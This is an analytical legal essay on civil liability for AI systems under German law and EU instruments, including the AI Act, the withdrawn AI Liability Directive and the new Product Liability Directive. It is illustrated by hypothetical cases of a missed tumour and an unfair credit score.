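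## How the regulation bears on claims for damages

The AI Act, like the 2021 proposal, contains no claim for damages. Liability therefore remains a matter of national law, part of which implements EU directives, as Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* points out. A German claimant has to rely on a German rule and persuade a court that a breach of the AI Act matters under that rule.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for tumours in lung scans. The provider trained it almost entirely on scans of older smokers, and it misses the tumour of a 35-year-old who never smoked. Doctors find the tumour a year later, when it is much harder to treat. Suppose also that a credit bureau's program gives a borrower too low a score. The bank refuses the loan, and the borrower pays another lender €3,000 more in interest.

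The patient has a contract with the hospital and may be able to sue under it. But neither of them has a contract with the company that developed the program.

### The duty of care

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code makes people liable if they intentionally or carelessly injure someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right. The patient's injury is clearly of this kind, but the patient still has to show that the provider or the hospital neglected its duty of care.

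Judges have to work out what precautions a careful software company takes, because the Code does not list them, and the AI Act gives them a detailed starting point. If the Act requires providers to check that their data are representative, a provider that never compared its scans with the patients it expected will struggle to show that it was careful. So will a hospital that ignored a warning in the instructions about younger patients. However, German courts generally treat such safety rules as a minimum and can require further precautions if the danger was obvious.

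Spindler's chapter in his volume with Muriel Ciceri does not discuss this use of the draft AI Act, but it makes a related point about product liability. Spindler writes that Article 15 of the draft, on robustness and cybersecurity, helps define the safety people may expect from an AI system. German courts judge a manufacturer's design by much the same expectations under section 823(1), so his point should apply there too.

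Spindler also notes a weakness of fault liability. If a supplier provided the training data, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it took due care, for instance in choosing and checking the supplier. The patient then gets no damages from the manufacturer, even if the data were bad.

The borrower's claim fails earlier, because section 823(1) does not cover purely financial loss, as Wilmer notes in *KI-Haftungsfragen*. Section 824, on false statements that endanger someone's credit, is also of little help, because it applies to statements of fact and the Federal Court of Justice has treated a credit assessment as an opinion.

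### The protective statute

Spindler expected the AI Act to lead to civil claims through Section 823(2), which can cover financial loss. A claim under it requires a culpable breach of what German lawyers call a protective statute.

Spindler does not sort the draft's articles into protective rules and others. A court would have to, since a law can protect individuals in some provisions and only organise the work of authorities in others. It would ask whether the particular rule is meant to protect individuals, whether the claimant is one of them, and whether the rule is meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

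The patient's case looks good on all of these points. The data requirements exist partly to protect health, and unrepresentative data endanger patients like this one. A provider's failure to register its system would be a much weaker basis for a claim, because registration mainly helps the authorities. Spindler similarly finds it obvious, when discussing the later liability draft, that only duties meant to protect the injured person should help a claimant, not duties to inform authorities.

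The borrower's case is harder. The AI Act protects fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against, so a borrower who got a low score because of her sex has a decent argument. A borrower whose score was low because the program handled irregular incomes badly has to argue that the data rules also protect people's interest in cheap credit, which seems hard to defend.

German courts will not decide this alone, though. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that the EU's approval rules for cars did not protect buyers from the financial loss of purchasing a diesel with illegal emissions software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2023 that the rules did protect individual buyers, and three months later the German court began to allow damages of 5% to 15% of the purchase price. Something similar could happen with the AI Act, but claimants cannot rely on it. They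 also have to wait until the postponed high-risk duties apply.

### Defects and the value of a standard

Legal 500's *Germany Product Liability* explains that a claimant under Germany's existing Product Liability Act has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can reasonably expect.

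A breach of the AI Act is good evidence of a defect, because people can reasonably expect a medical program to meet the legal requirements. It isn't conclusive, because some breaches, such as a missing signature on a declaration of conformity, don't affect how well the program reads scans.

The reverse case, in which the provider has met every requirement of the AI Act or a harmonised standard, matters more to companies. Spindler expected technical standards to carry considerable weight in deciding whether a product is safe enough, but nowhere treated them as a complete defence. Product liability law excuses a manufacturer if complying with mandatory law caused the defect. This exception rarely applies to harmonised standards, because the manufacturer was free to choose another solution.

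This seems right. Suppose the standard requires a test only of average accuracy, and the lung program passes. If the provider knew it had almost no scans of younger non-smokers, the test result shouldn't protect it from the patient's claim. The AI Act itself lets authorities withdraw a compliant system that is dangerous, so compliance doesn't guarantee safety. A provider that followed the standard and had no reason to suspect a gap has a much stronger defence, at least where liability depends on fault.

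### The draft AI Liability Directive

Claimants would have difficulty proving their case by any of these routes. The patient doesn't know what data the provider used, and even with the data could hardly show that the program would have found the tumour if the provider had selected different data.

In September 2022, the European Commission tried to address this with its draft AI Liability Directive (*Richtlinie über KI-Haftung*), which would have adapted national rules on fault liability outside contracts. The directive would have made existing claims easier to prove, without creating new ones. It covered claims for injury, financial loss or discrimination, provided national law compensated that kind of harm.

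Article 3 dealt with evidence about high-risk systems. The borrower would first ask the credit bureau for the relevant documents. If the bureau refused, the borrower could ask a court to order disclosure, presenting facts that made the claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and had to protect trade secrets. If the bureau was the defendant and disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, though the bureau could rebut this presumption.

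Spindler saw problems with the disclosure rules for both claimants and companies. Claimants first had to know that a high-risk system was involved, and a company's refusal to answer their initial request had no consequences by itself. For companies, he thought disclosure had considerable "blackmail potential", because a claimant with a weak case might demand source code or training data, and the draft did not say clearly enough how detailed a request had to be. He preferred to give secret documents only to an independent person bound to confidentiality, as German courts do in patent cases. The claimant would lose little, since few borrowers could understand the source code themselves.

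Article 4 dealt with causation. A court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, under three conditions:

- The claimant proved the fault, or the court presumed it after the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to consist in breaching a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
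- The claimant showed that the output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage.

If the bureau had neglected its data, and this was likely to affect scores like the borrower's, the court would presume that the bad data caused the low score, a link hidden inside the program. The borrower would only have to show that the low score led to the refusal and the extra interest.

A claimant could rely on the presumption of causation against a provider of a high-risk system only if the provider had breached its AI Act duties on data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy or security, or its duty to correct or recall a faulty system. Against a professional user, the claimant had to prove that the user had ignored the instructions or fed in irrelevant data. The presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant had enough evidence and expertise to prove causation without it.

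For AI systems that were not high-risk, the court also had to find that proving causation was excessively difficult for the claimant. Spindler thought this condition would exclude almost no claimants, because the black-box effect makes proof difficult for all of them.

He had a more serious objection to a recital that excluded cases where the AI system only advised a person, who then made the decision. The Commission argued that causation is easy to trace when a human is involved. Spindler did not see why the black box should matter less in such cases, and doubted that the exclusion was compatible with the AI Act's requirement of human oversight. If a radiologist saw no warning in the program's result and sent the patient home, the provider could argue that the directive didn't apply because a doctor made the decision. The borrower would have the same problem if a loan officer had signed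 the refusal. The AI Act requires human oversight of all high-risk systems, so the exclusion might have removed many of the cases for which the Commission wrote the directive.

### The draft Product Liability Directive

Spindler considered the other draft of September 2022 much more important. It replaced the 1985 directive on which the German Product Liability Act rests, and it settled an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether it came in a device, as a download or from the cloud. He called this a long-overdue "small revolution". reuschlaw's *AI and software in the context of product liability and product safety* also considers the new product rules much more far-reaching than the AI drafts that got most of the attention.

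The developer of an AI system would be a manufacturer, liable without fault. The same would apply to suppliers of components, including connected services the product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. Spindler concluded that a company supplying data to an AI system could easily become liable too. The Commission exempted open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but he pointed out that companies often bundle free programs with paid maintenance, and an injured person can hardly tell whether the software was developed commercially.

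The draft also covered changes to software after its sale. As long as a manufacturer controlled a program, it would be liable for defects caused by updates, missing security updates or what the program learned. The manufacturer could limit this liability by giving up control, and Spindler noted that the draft did not generally require it to offer permanent support.

Claimants still had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court could order disclosure, roughly as under the AI draft. It had to presume a defect if the manufacturer disobeyed such an order, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or breached mandatory safety rules intended to protect against the damage that had occurred. This last presumption would help the patient if the lung program's data did not meet the AI Act's requirements, because the manufacturer would then have to prove that the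 program was not defective.

Spindler argued that missing documentation or logs, which Articles 11 and 12 of the draft AI Act required, would also trigger the presumption. Without logs, the patient can't find out what went wrong, so it is fair to make the company that failed to keep them bear the uncertainty. Under the AI Liability Directive, by contrast, a breach of these two articles would not have triggered the presumption of causation against a provider.

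If the claimant proved a defect and the damage was typical of it, the court would also presume causation. Spindler read this strictly, so a merely presumed defect would not be enough. Where technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, another rule could help the claimant establish both defect and causation, provided the claimant showed that both were likely. Spindler asked why a claimant who could demand disclosure should face excessive difficulties at all, and suggested that courts try disclosure first.

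The draft Product Liability Directive would not have helped the borrower who got a worse loan, because it covered only injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. Spindler saw that the AI Liability Directive still had a purpose of its own here, because it could help businesses and victims of discrimination, whom product liability law leaves out.

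### Liability without fault or defect

Even without a fault requirement, product liability is not fully strict, because a court must still decide that the product should have been safer. RAILS's *Product Liability in the Age of AI* contrasts this with German road traffic law, under which the keeper of a car is liable for an accident even if nobody did anything wrong and the car was in perfect order.

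This difference matters for AI. Suppose the lung program misses 3 tumours in 100, and good radiologists miss 6. A court may well find the program as safe as anyone can expect, and then patients whose tumours it misses would get nothing from the manufacturer. Under strict liability they would be compensated, and the cost would become part of the price of using the program.

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. An expert group advising the Commission had also supported strict liability for some uses. The Commission decided against strict liability in 2022 to avoid slowing AI development, and planned to revisit the question later.

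In the Münster paper of January 2023, Spindler argued for a stricter model than the Commission's. He is more cautious in his chapter, where he concludes that leaving strict liability out of the AI Liability Directive "still seems justifiable", given how far the other draft went, but sees some arguments for extending it to operators. He contrasts operators with manufacturers here, so he evidently means whoever runs a system, such as the hospital. Many of the websites cited in the chapter were last visited in autumn 2022, so he may have written it before the paper, and the difference need not mean that he changed his mind. He also does not specify in the chapter which systems strict liability should cover.

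The chapter's best argument challenges the Commission's decision to spare operators strict liability in order to protect innovation. Yet the Commission extended liability without fault to software manufacturers and their suppliers, which do most of the innovating. If they can bear it, it is hard to see why a hospital that merely uses their product could not. In a passage on small companies, Spindler adds the economic reason for liability: a business should bear the costs it causes others, whatever its size, because size makes no difference to the victim.

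Gerhard Wagner, a private law scholar at Humboldt University in Berlin, wants manufacturers to be liable because they decide how an AI system behaves, whereas the hospital can't make the program better at reading scans. He praised the product liability draft and doubted that a second directive was needed. His reply is strong where the manufacturer runs the program from its own servers, but weaker where the user makes the decisions that matter, for instance by using the program on patients it wasn't designed for or by retraining it. The patient also knows the hospital but may never find out who supplied the training data. If the hospital had to pay first, it could recover the money from the manufacturer, though this would mean a second dispute and more legal costs.

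Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, criticised the package as half-hearted. He would impose truly strict liability for some high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as medical AI and self-driving cars. For systems such as credit scoring programs, which would be useless if they never turned anyone down, he proposed only rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation.

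This distinction answers the question that Spindler's chapter leaves open, and it seems right. Strict liability works for the patient because a missed tumour is plainly a harm, but a rejected loan application is a harm only if the rejection was wrong, and a court has to examine the score to find that out.

Christiane Wendehorst, who teaches private law in Vienna, likewise separates risks to safety from risks to fundamental rights and thinks they may need different liability rules. One possibility for fundamental rights risks is to treat a program like an employee, so that a bank is liable for its scoring system as it would be for a clerk. This would achieve less in Germany because, outside contracts, section 831 of the Civil Code lets employers escape liability by showing that they chose and supervised the employee carefully.

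### What became of the drafts

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. The presumption of causation in Article 4 of the directive therefore never became law.

The Parliament and the Council adopted the new Product Liability Directive in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the main features of the draft, including the treatment of software as a product and the presumption of defect after a breach of safety rules. Its recitals give missing logs as an example of such a breach, as Spindler had argued. According to Chambers, courts now directly consider a failure to meet the safety requirements for high-risk AI products when assessing whether a product is defective.

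Member states have to write the directive into national law. In December 2025, the German government approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act, intended to take effect on the directive's start date. Programs put on the market before then generally stay under the old rules, so a patient injured in 2027 may still have to argue about whether software is a product. Even under the new rules, a breach of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices can't trigger the presumption of defect until those requirements apply in August 2028. Until then, a patient has to rely on a breach of the existing safety rules for medical devices.

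The recitals of the new directive state that purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability under it. The borrower's most promising claim is probably under the GDPR, which Spindler noted the draft left untouched. Article 82 of the GDPR provides compensation for financial loss as well as other harm, and the company must prove that it was not responsible. But the borrower must first show a breach of data protection law. This is fairly easy if the bureau stored the wrong income, and much harder if every entry was correct but the program produced a bad result from them.
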